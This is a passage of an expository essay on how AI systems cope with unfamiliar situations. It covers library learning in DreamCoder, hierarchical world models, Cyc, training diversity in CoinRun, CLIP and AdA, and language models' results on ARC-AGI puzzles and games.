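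DreamCoder adds a command to its library if doing so shortens the library and the solutions combined. Suppose eight solutions contain the same ten-symbol fragment, which takes up 80 symbols. Storing the fragment once and replacing each copy with a one-symbol name takes 18. The part that solutions share isn't always visible, so the program also rewrites them in equivalent forms. From one solution that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number, it extracted the general operation of applying a function to every item.

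In one experiment, DreamCoder worked on 109 problems about lists of numbers and added around 20 commands. It first learned a command that keeps only the items that meet a condition. It used this command to find the largest number in a list, then used the new command to find the nth largest. It then sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest, and so on. Its sorting program makes five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. Written with only the original commands, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

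Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, which required changes such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." Before training, it solved 3.7% of them within ten minutes each. After training on 128 other problems, it solved 79.6%. In every domain where they made the comparison, versions that couldn't add building blocks to the library, or couldn't practice choosing among them by dreaming, solved fewer new problems.

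Like an analogy, a stored command can capture what different problems have in common. Starting with general commands for arithmetic and lists, DreamCoder learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. It created a command for forces that weaken with the square of the distance, and used it for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. DreamCoder found this shared structure by shortening its own solutions, whereas somebody had to give SME two descriptions to compare.

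It did, however, build a separate library for each domain, and the researchers chose the problems it learned from. If no problem in a collection is easy enough to solve with the original commands, the program can't extract its first new command. The results are strong evidence that building blocks help with harder problems in a familiar domain, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar domains.

### Predicting further ahead in less detail

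DreamCoder works with symbols, but a robot has to start from camera images. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture for this in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". It centers on a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to actions. LeCun argued that the model should predict a compact representation of what comes next rather than every pixel, so that it doesn't have to predict how each leaf on a tree will move. He called this a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and proposed stacking several, with the higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail.

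Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from large amounts of video but planned at only one level. A version for robots, V-JEPA 2-AC, also learned to predict the effects of an arm's movements. To plan, it turns images of the current situation and the goal into lists of numbers, simulates many sequences of movements, and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

According to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), this was enough for simple reaching and grasping in unfamiliar surroundings. But given only an image of the final result, the robot never picked up an object and put it somewhere else. The robot may have to move its hand away from the final position to fetch the object, and a planner that always moves closer to the goal will reject that move.

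The researchers added a second model that makes longer jumps into the future. Its planner finds a series of intermediate states that lead to the goal, and the original planner tries to reach the first of them. Both then plan again from the new situation. They also added a second level to another system, which had to find its way through mazes it hadn't trained on:

| Task | Success with one level | Success with two levels |
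|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Cross new mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

The upper model's advantage comes partly from making fewer predictions. To look two seconds ahead, it makes one prediction, while the lower model makes up to 16 in a row, each based on the last, so its errors accumulate. The lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds.

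This system largely avoids the problem of discovering subgoals. During training, it learned to predict from one moment to another, chosen at random or at fixed intervals. In use, it searched for intermediate states that would lead to the goal. It was not told that grasping the cup was an important stage, and it didn't learn a list of such stages. Some of its failures were near misses, probably because the subgoals were too coarse to guide precise movements.

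*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, came closer to his original proposal by giving each level its own representation. In tests, a simulated four-legged robot crossed a maze 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. The upper levels lost much of the information about the robot's leg positions but kept its location. Nobody specified which information to keep, but training favours information that a level can predict, and leg positions change too quickly to predict far ahead. Similarly, in Simon's building, one thermometer per room is enough over longer periods.

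The upper levels discarded little when the fast and slow parts of a scene changed at similar speeds, as in tasks that involved pushing or lifting a block. Adding a third level made performance much worse in one of these tasks, probably because the recordings were too short, which left the model with only 58% of the usual training data.

A preference for predictable information can also make a model discard the information that matters most. In recordings of real robots, the room and lighting differed between recordings but hardly changed within each. The model learned to represent the room, which was easy to predict, and discarded the moving arm, so its planning score fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues solved this by also training the model to infer the action taken between two successive states, which it could not do without representing the arm. With this change, two levels again did better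 than one, although the test only compared the model's plans with recorded movements and didn't use a physical robot.

Planning on several levels still takes a lot of computation, because each level starts with up to 800 candidate plans and improves them step by step. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces this process with a single pass that proposes several plans, and the system chooses the best one. This may make hierarchical planning more practical, but it doesn't address how to choose the levels. Most of these experiments also made tasks longer rather than less familiar, except for those with new mazes or unfamiliar surroundings for the robot.

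### A hierarchy that mattered less than it seemed

When a system with a hierarchical design does well, the hierarchy may not be the reason. One example comes from the ARC puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a network of the same name (HRM) with only 27 million weights. Its design, loosely modelled on the brain, links a slow part for overall planning with a fast part for details. The paper attributed HRM's success on ARC puzzles, Sudoku and mazes, after training on about 1,000 examples, to this hierarchy. HRM's reported score on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of ARC puzzles, was 41%.

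ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested the network on the benchmark's hidden puzzles. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The first score was impressive for such a small network, so the team changed the network's parts one at a time to find out what was responsible.

Replacing the two-part design with an ordinary transformer of the same size brought the score within about five percentage points of HRM's, even though the transformer was untuned and used less computation. Repeated refinement, in which HRM feeds its answer back into itself to try to improve it, had a much larger effect. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Refinement helped mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored more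 than 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had to answer in one pass.

ARC Prize also found that HRM can work only on puzzles whose examples it has already trained on. When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, but not the example pairs, so it has to learn the meaning of each code in training. When the team removed the 560 puzzles outside the public test from HRM's training data, its score on that test fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM therefore learned most of what it needed from the test puzzles' own examples, and relatively little from building blocks it could carry over from other puzzles.

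The Tiny Recursive Model, a later design by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, made the hierarchy look even less important. It repeatedly applies a single network with just 7 million weights. ARC Prize reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise notes that one small network used this way can match or beat more complicated hierarchical designs.

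These results are strong evidence against crediting HRM's success to its two speeds of processing. They have much less bearing on Simon's argument, which concerned stable parts that a system can reuse. DreamCoder stores such parts in a library and can build on them, whereas HRM has two levels of computation but no comparable library. Refinement may even have provided some of the benefit Simon expected from partial results, since each pass starts from an earlier attempt.

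### When building blocks get in the way

A larger library isn't always better. Ellis and colleagues point out that the difficulty of a search is roughly the number of choices at each step raised to the power of the number of steps. A new command can make solutions shorter, but it also adds a choice at every step.

Suppose the robot that needs a 20-move plan has four routines of five moves each, in addition to its four basic moves. It now has eight choices at each step. If four of the routines in the right order will reach the goal, it has to consider at most 8⁴, or 4,096, four-step sequences. If none of the routines is useful, there are 8²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, about a million times as many as without the routines. A guide that predicts which routines are relevant, such as DreamCoder's neural network, can shorten the search. But the guide was trained on familiar problems, so its predictions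 may be least reliable in a new kind of situation.

Hierarchy is most useful when a new situation rearranges familiar parts. A new maze still has corridors, and a new list problem may still require finding the largest number. Hierarchy is less useful when the parts have changed. For example, in the version of Dubey's video game with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, routines such as "climb the ladder" no longer worked.

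Building blocks do the most harm when a system cannot check them. Suppose one dial on Simon's safe clicks at the wrong setting. The thief sets all ten dials by their clicks, and the door stays shut. He will never open it if he trusts every click, but if he suspects that one was wrong, he can try the other 99 settings of each dial, one dial at a time, and open the safe within 990 more tries.

DreamCoder can avoid a misleading command because it keeps its original ones, though the search may then take too long to be practical. The model that discarded information about the robot's arm could not have recovered it by searching longer, because its planner could only compare representations that left the arm out. The researchers had to notice what was missing and change the training.

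## Wider knowledge and wider training as the alternative remedy

Developers also usually deal with brittleness by changing the training. Many doubt that a system needs a special mechanism for analogy or hierarchy. They think systems fail outside their training domain because the domain was too small, and that the remedy is to enlarge it until it covers almost everything.

Evidence about people gives this view some support. The players in Dubey's study struggled without familiar clues, so perhaps people aren't especially good at handling unfamiliar situations but know enough that fewer situations are unfamiliar to them.

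Developers can enlarge a system's domain by writing down more knowledge or by training it on more varied examples. Cyc, which Lenat began in 1984, is the most ambitious attempt to write the knowledge down.

### What Cyc's builders wrote down

Lenat and colleagues thought that machine learning and language-understanding programs had both been hard to scale up because they lacked a large base of real-world knowledge. To supply it, Cyc's builders concentrated on what a writer assumes every reader already knows. In an example from Panton and colleagues, anyone who reads that President Lincoln was assassinated also knows that he wasn't President two months later, that his killer was on the same continent, and that nobody can assassinate a chair.

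A general common-sense rule can catch mistakes that no programmer foresaw. One of the paper's examples is "Inanimate objects don't get diseases". If a program also stores the facts that a car is an inanimate object and measles is a disease, it can infer that the rusty Chevrolet doesn't have measles. The same rule covers rusty ships and spotted wallpaper, even if nobody thought of them. Cyc used similar reasoning to conclude that the Earth can't run a marathon. This is a good reply to the complaint that a bigger rule book is still only a list of foreseen cases.

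Most everyday rules have exceptions, however. Dogs have four legs, but some have lost one. Cyc therefore gives each statement one of five truth values: always true, true by default, unknown, false by default, or always false. When arguments conflict, it weighs them and, other things being equal, prefers a rule that has no exceptions. If one rule implies by default that the car has measles and another implies, without exceptions, that it can't, Cyc would reject the diagnosis.

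The truth of a statement can also depend on context. Vampires have sharp teeth in stories, but in reality there are no vampires. Cyc keeps such statements in separate collections, which its builders called microtheories. Statements in one microtheory must be consistent with each other but can contradict those in another.

Wider knowledge could also help when no rule fits, by supplying material for analogies. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that people often compare a situation with something apparently unrelated, which they can do only if they already know about it. But most of Gick and Holyoak's participants didn't think of the fortress story when they needed it. A larger store of knowledge contains more useful analogies, but a program also has more to search through to find them.

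### How far Cyc got

Cyc's builders entered this knowledge by hand because they believed a program needed common sense before it could learn from text. For example, it takes common sense to tell that "they" means the police in "The police arrested the protestors because they feared violence", but means the protestors if "advocated" replaces "feared". Panton and colleagues also doubted that any textbook would state facts as obvious as that people who die stay dead. They planned to build the foundation first, then teach Cyc to understand language, and finally have it make discoveries by itself.

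Cyc's builders expected to need at least a million facts. According to an archival essay by Yuxi Liu, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc grew to about 30 million statements and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That is about 15,000 statements per person-year, compared with about 100 rules a year at Michie's estimate of two debugged rules a week, although a statement like "mercury is a metal" takes far less work than a tested medical rule. The project therefore overcame much of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, but the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came, and Liu concludes that Cyc failed.

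Other assessments of Cyc are more favorable. In *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Cyc's makers said the system was ready for commercial use. Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), called it a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need to go beyond logic, though he had never managed to use it himself. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, argued that somebody still has to achieve what Lenat attempted. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of 32 that includes two of Cyc's builders, says the goal of such a resource persists.

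Cyc's history is weak evidence about whether wider knowledge cures brittleness. The system was proprietary and never took part in public benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell whether programs connected to it handled unforeseen cases better. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this secrecy may also explain Cyc's lukewarm reception.

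The history is better evidence that hand-written common sense doesn't have to come first. Language models learned from text without it, and current ones can easily answer the questions about Lincoln and the protestors. When Lenat and Marcus called language models brittle in 2023, one of their examples was that ChatGPT had told them Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies. They proposed combining language models with a reasoner like Cyc. Current models rarely make such simple mistakes, so the best remaining argument for the combination is probably that people can check each step of Cyc's reasoning.

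### More levels of the same game

It is easier to measure the effect of wider training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the game CoinRun for this purpose. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, always for 256 million steps, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The larger of their two main networks solved these percentages:

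| Levels in training set | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels can do well on them by memorizing much of what it meets. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between its performance on old and new levels almost disappears. Random mazes required even more variety, with agents solving 87% of new mazes after training on 16,000 and 99% after training on 128,000. Variety alone was not enough, since a smaller network solved only 90% of new CoinRun levels even with an unlimited supply of training levels.

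A simple calculation shows why variety helps and where it stops helping. Suppose a shortcut fails in a fraction p of the levels that a generator can produce. The probability that a training set of N levels includes at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 0.001, this probability is about 10% for 100 levels and 98% for 4,000. If p is 0, the probability is 0 however many levels the agent plays. One failure may not be enough to change the agent's behaviour, but if the shortcut never fails, the agent has no reason to abandon it, as with the agents that ran past the moved coin.

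### What CLIP had already seen

Researchers can check what a game's generator varies, but it is much harder to determine what a collection of pictures from the internet covers. CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them. It classifies a picture by finding the description that fits it best. Most earlier networks had trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled images, mainly photographs. When researchers collected new test photographs by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet's, ImageNet networks typically lost 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost 6. CLIP was also far better at recognizing objects in sketches.

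Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five explanations: the number of images, the kinds of images, the text used in training, the text used in testing, and CLIP's training objective. A network that is better overall will usually also do better on altered images, so they needed a measure that allowed for this. They used effective robustness,

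ρ = A − β(a)

where A is the network's accuracy on the altered images, a is its accuracy on ordinary ones, and β(a) is the accuracy on altered images that one would expect from an ImageNet network with the same a.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels, and the first was no more robust than the second. Earlier work had shown that adding more images of the same kinds doesn't increase effective robustness either. Nearly all of CLIP's advantage came from the greater diversity of its training images.

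CLIP's diverse training data might have taught it more general features, or might just have included pictures like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public collection of images and captions. For each test sketch, they removed every training image that resembled it more closely than anything in ImageNet did, which eliminated 8.3 million of 201 million images. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the rest, and it scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% without the removal. An ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures would have scored about 14%, so CLIP's effective robustness was still about 31 percentage points. Close look-alikes therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's success.

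But the training set still contained millions of other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, and used it to build a set of 57 million photographs. CLIP trained on this set identified 17.8% of the renditions in their tests. When they replaced 16 million photographs with renditions, the figure rose to 42.1%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Relative to CLIP trained normally, CLIP trained without renditions did about as badly with 57 million images as with 4 million, so more photographs alone probably wouldn't close the gap.

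The two experiments are compatible if CLIP can combine what it has learned. A network trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats might recognize a sketch of a dog, a possibility the 2023 paper left open. Removing look-alikes from the training data takes out the dog sketches but leaves sketches of other things, while removing all renditions takes out the style as well.

The 2024 paper concludes that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains. This conclusion is too strong, because the network trained only on photographs still recognized many renditions. Networks that had seen more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. If a network can recombine objects and styles, its training set needn't contain every combination. A thousand objects in ten styles make 10,000 combinations but only 1,010 separate things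 to learn. That makes enlarging the domain much more practical, although a style missing from the training set remains a problem.

### Robots that train in many simulated worlds

Roboticists face a similar problem when they train robots in simulators, which never match reality exactly. One solution, domain randomization, is to vary the simulation so much that the real world is just one more variation. Josh Tobin and colleagues demonstrated it in their 2017 paper "Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World". They trained a network to locate objects in simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The images didn't look realistic, but the network could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

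In 2019 OpenAI used a related method to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The software varied properties such as the cube's size and friction, and widened the range whenever the network performed well. The real hand could keep working in a rubber glove or with two fingers tied together, though its training had included neither. It was still unreliable and completed only 20% of the hardest scrambles.

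The hand's network also had a memory, and its performance improved during an attempt as it gained experience with the cube. No fixed way of moving works well with both a slippery cube and a sticky one, so a network that has to handle both does better if it first detects which one the hand is holding. Sufficiently varied training can therefore reward a system for learning on the spot, which is a separate benefit from covering more situations.

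### Training a system to learn new rules

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied this idea on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combined a landscape, a goal and rules about objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they came close together. Some or all of the rules could be hidden, in which case the agent had to discover them by experiment.

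AdA attempted each task several times, for 10 to 40 seconds at a time. The world reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory. Over many tasks, training strengthened ways of exploring and remembering that led to higher rewards. This is called meta-learning, or learning how to learn. After training, the team froze the network's weights, so the agent could improve at a new task only by using what it remembered from earlier attempts.

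The team trained AdA on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion, using an automatic curriculum to select those just beyond the agent's current ability. This worked much better than choosing tasks at random, because most random tasks were too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, had found little benefit from ordering ordinary pictures by difficulty.

More attempts improved AdA's performance on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 other tasks designed by people, it improved about as quickly from one attempt to the next as human players did. In one of these tasks, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. AdA tried different combinations until it found the right one, then repeated the solution more efficiently.

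Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also improved performance on new tasks, especially the ones AdA found hardest. But people could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In one, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training. AdA had learned to discover new rules, but the rules and objects came from a familiar set, and it did badly when a task required an unfamiliar kind of action.

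In their 2023 paper, "Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network", Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used meta-learning to teach a network to combine words. In the tasks, if the invented word "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. The words had different meanings in each training task, so the network had to work them out from a few examples instead of memorizing them. On new tasks of this kind, the network and people were both right about 80% of the time.

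Marcus's digit-copying network was trained on a single task, and nothing in that task required it to treat the last digit like the others. Lake and Baroni used a standard transformer, but their training required it to learn a general way of combining words. It still failed at tasks where the correct answer was longer than any in its training.

### Knowledge and practice together

In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team combined wider knowledge with wider training. The team started with Gemini, a model that already had broad knowledge from text and images, and trained it on recordings of people playing in ten virtual worlds. The model then practised in those worlds by reinforcement learning. Like a human player, the resulting agent sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse.

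Neither knowledge nor practice was enough alone. Without the extra training, two versions of Gemini completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the training worlds, even after considerable work on their instructions. The earlier SIMA 1 had learned to play many games but lacked Gemini's knowledge. In Minecraft, which neither agent had practised, SIMA 1 succeeded at only 2 of 50 kinds of task, compared with 26 for SIMA 2. In ASKA, another unfamiliar game, about Viking survival, SIMA 1 struggled to find a campfire because it looked different from those it knew, while SIMA 2 identified one in the distance and went to it.

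SIMA 2 had not practised playing Minecraft, but Gemini had already been exposed to the game because the internet is full of material about it. ASKA is a better test because it first came out in 2024, though it also involves familiar activities such as gathering wood and building.

People who had played video games, but not Minecraft or ASKA, completed about 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks on their first attempt. The team thought SIMA 2's initial performance was approaching this level but warned against a direct comparison, because people's failures were more often due to running out of time and agents' to poor exploration. People were also no longer beginners after two or three tasks.

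SIMA 2 can also improve in an unfamiliar game, but through further training. One Gemini model sets tasks, another scores videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on the results. After several rounds in the game ASKA, it scored above 50, the threshold for success, on every task in a fixed set. In effect, the system adds the new game to its own training domain. This only works if Gemini can recognize success in the game, and it is slower than remembering what happened in the last attempt.

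Adding skills can also weaken old ones. After its game training, SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science.

### Whether training can produce the missing ability

Mitchell's fourth premise was that wider training cannot replace the ability to form new descriptions, but some experimental evidence now suggests that training can produce that ability. Lake and Baroni's network and AdA both learned new rules from a few examples or attempts, without any change to their weights.

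These results also weaken Mitchell's objection that a system which needs thousands of examples has already failed. AdA needed billions of training steps, but only a few attempts at a new task. People also learn for a long time before anyone tests how quickly they adapt, though AdA's experience was far more repetitive than a childhood and covered a much simpler world.

The kind of variety in training matters more than the amount. More photographs did little to prepare CLIP for drawings, and more levels could not teach the CoinRun agent to pursue the coin. The rules varied across AdA's tasks and were often hidden, so the agent had to find out how each new world worked to do well. Such training seems more likely to teach a system to get oriented than more examples of one fixed task.

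The premise is still plausible for anything the training leaves out. CLIP had trouble with a style missing from its training, AdA with an unfamiliar use of tools, and Lake and Baroni's network with longer answers. A model trained on most of what people have written and photographed may have few such gaps, but nobody can list them in advance. The experiments on agents also didn't test whether they could work out what they were supposed to achieve, which is an important part of getting oriented. AdA received a coded description of its goal, and SIMA 2 received instructions in words.

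## Games without instructions as a test of getting oriented

The people who ran AdA and SIMA 2 gave them their goals. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules and goals players have to discover. It is the third test in a series that began in 2019. The first two used puzzles that stayed hard for AI much longer than most tests, and the way systems overcame them influenced the design of the third.

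### How systems overcame the grid puzzles

ARC Prize tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing answers doesn't help. In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entries reached 53.5%, using networks that kept training on each new puzzle's examples.

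Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when given 172 times as much computation. Chollet said that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown (quoted in Willison, 2024).

The Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the format but used rules with more steps, so a typical puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 at a medium setting scored 53% on the first set and 3% on the second. People's scores fell much less. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that individuals solve 76% of the first set on average and 60% of the second. By December 2026 the best competition entry had solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2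 puzzles.

Part of this progress probably came from training on similar puzzles. Language models receive the grids as numbers that stand for colours. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the numbers, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC codes. The Foundation's paper on the new games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

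The same paper describes how a developer could exploit the format. A model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, even a hidden puzzle will probably resemble one the model has practised on. The Foundation believes this happened with both sets, whether or not anyone intended it.

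The colour code shows that the format was familiar to Gemini, though not that it had seen the hidden puzzles, and it still had to find their rules. High scores are therefore weaker evidence of what Chollet called developer-aware generalization, which requires a situation to be new to the developers as well as the system.

### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games. The Foundation published 25 of them and keeps 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics, so practising on the public games should be of limited use.

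At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action, or click on a cell. The screen changes only after the player acts. The prompt tells a language model that it is playing a game and should win, but doesn't explain what winning involves or what the keys do.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes ft09, one of the public games. Some of its tiles have small patterns that show which neighbouring tiles should match a reference colour and which should differ from it. The player first has to discover that the patterns are clues rather than decoration. After that, the game is an ordinary logic puzzle.

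The designers allowed only core knowledge: objects that persist and collide, basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity, and agents that pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of things like keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The players in Dubey's experiment relied heavily on such pictures.

The designers also tried to make the games different from each other. They checked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. DreamCoder uses much the same method to find what its solutions have in common.

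Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, about once in 355 tries in a game called ls20. Later levels combine what the player has learned and may add something new. According to *Memento 3* (2026), the last level of ls20 hides everything outside the player's immediate surroundings.

The games test most parts of getting oriented. A player has to decide which cells form an object, find out what each action does, infer the goal, and abandon ideas that turn out to be wrong. But it doesn't have to detect that the situation is new, because every game obviously is. The games therefore wouldn't expose the main fault of a program like MYCIN, which was its failure to detect when a case was beyond it.

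### Human testers and a score based on actions

The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people attempted each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. The statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that each game met this threshold. OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

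The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an AI completes the level in a actions, its score, as *Schema* (2026) states it, is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. An AI that also takes 20 actions scores 100%. With 25 actions it scores (20/25)², or 64%. With 40 actions it scores 25%, and with 200 it scores 1%. If it finds a way to win in two actions, the limit of 1.15 stops this level from dominating the result.

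Squaring the ratio penalizes a player that tries everything until something works. Thinking does not lower the score, because only actions that affect the game count. To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. At that point, the model could score at most 4% on the level.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, so the weights add up to 21. A player that completes two levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 3/21, or 14%. A model that solved only the first level of every such game, using twice as many actions as people, would score 1.2% overall.

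### Three ways the spring models failed

The leading models did worse than that. At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why, the Foundation collected 160 replays of these two models on the public games, along with their reasoning. AI coding tools compared the reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common patterns.

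Most often, a model identified what an action did but didn't infer a general rule from it. In cd82, the player must reproduce a target picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step and had seen another key apply the paint by its sixth. It never combined these facts into a plan, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as a version of Breakout. Other replays contained references to Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. A slight visual resemblance was enough for a model to interpret the whole game as a familiar one, and it then wasted actions on moves that made sense only in the familiar game.

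Finally, a model could win a level with a wrong theory of how it worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy enough that the error didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered. Its first win was consistent with both the right theory and the wrong one, just as reaching the coin in CoinRun was with both "get the coin" and "move right".

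The two models had different weaknesses. Opus tended to settle on a theory early and act on it confidently even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In ar25, which involves mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the evidence about it is less direct. It comes from separate runs in which ARC Prize prompted the model for fuller explanations.

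### How much the models could remember

Some of these failures may have come less from the models than from the harness, the software that passes a language model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games, far above any earlier model but surprisingly low for a system that had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what its researchers found when they investigated the low score.

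The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but it had to work out again any reasoning it needed that wasn't in the notes.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 grids. Since Opus needed 37 actions for the first level of ka59, a model could start to lose its earliest observations soon after reaching the second level.

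OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarized a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

These findings cast some doubt on the earlier diagnosis. We would expect a player that loses its thoughts after every move to keep reopening questions it had already settled, as GPT-5.5 did. But memory loss can't explain everything, because Opus carried its theory about clicking from one level to the next, and the theory was wrong. Even with the new settings, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

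The Foundation had good reason to use a plain harness, since it wanted to measure the model rather than the skill of the people who prepared it for the test. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

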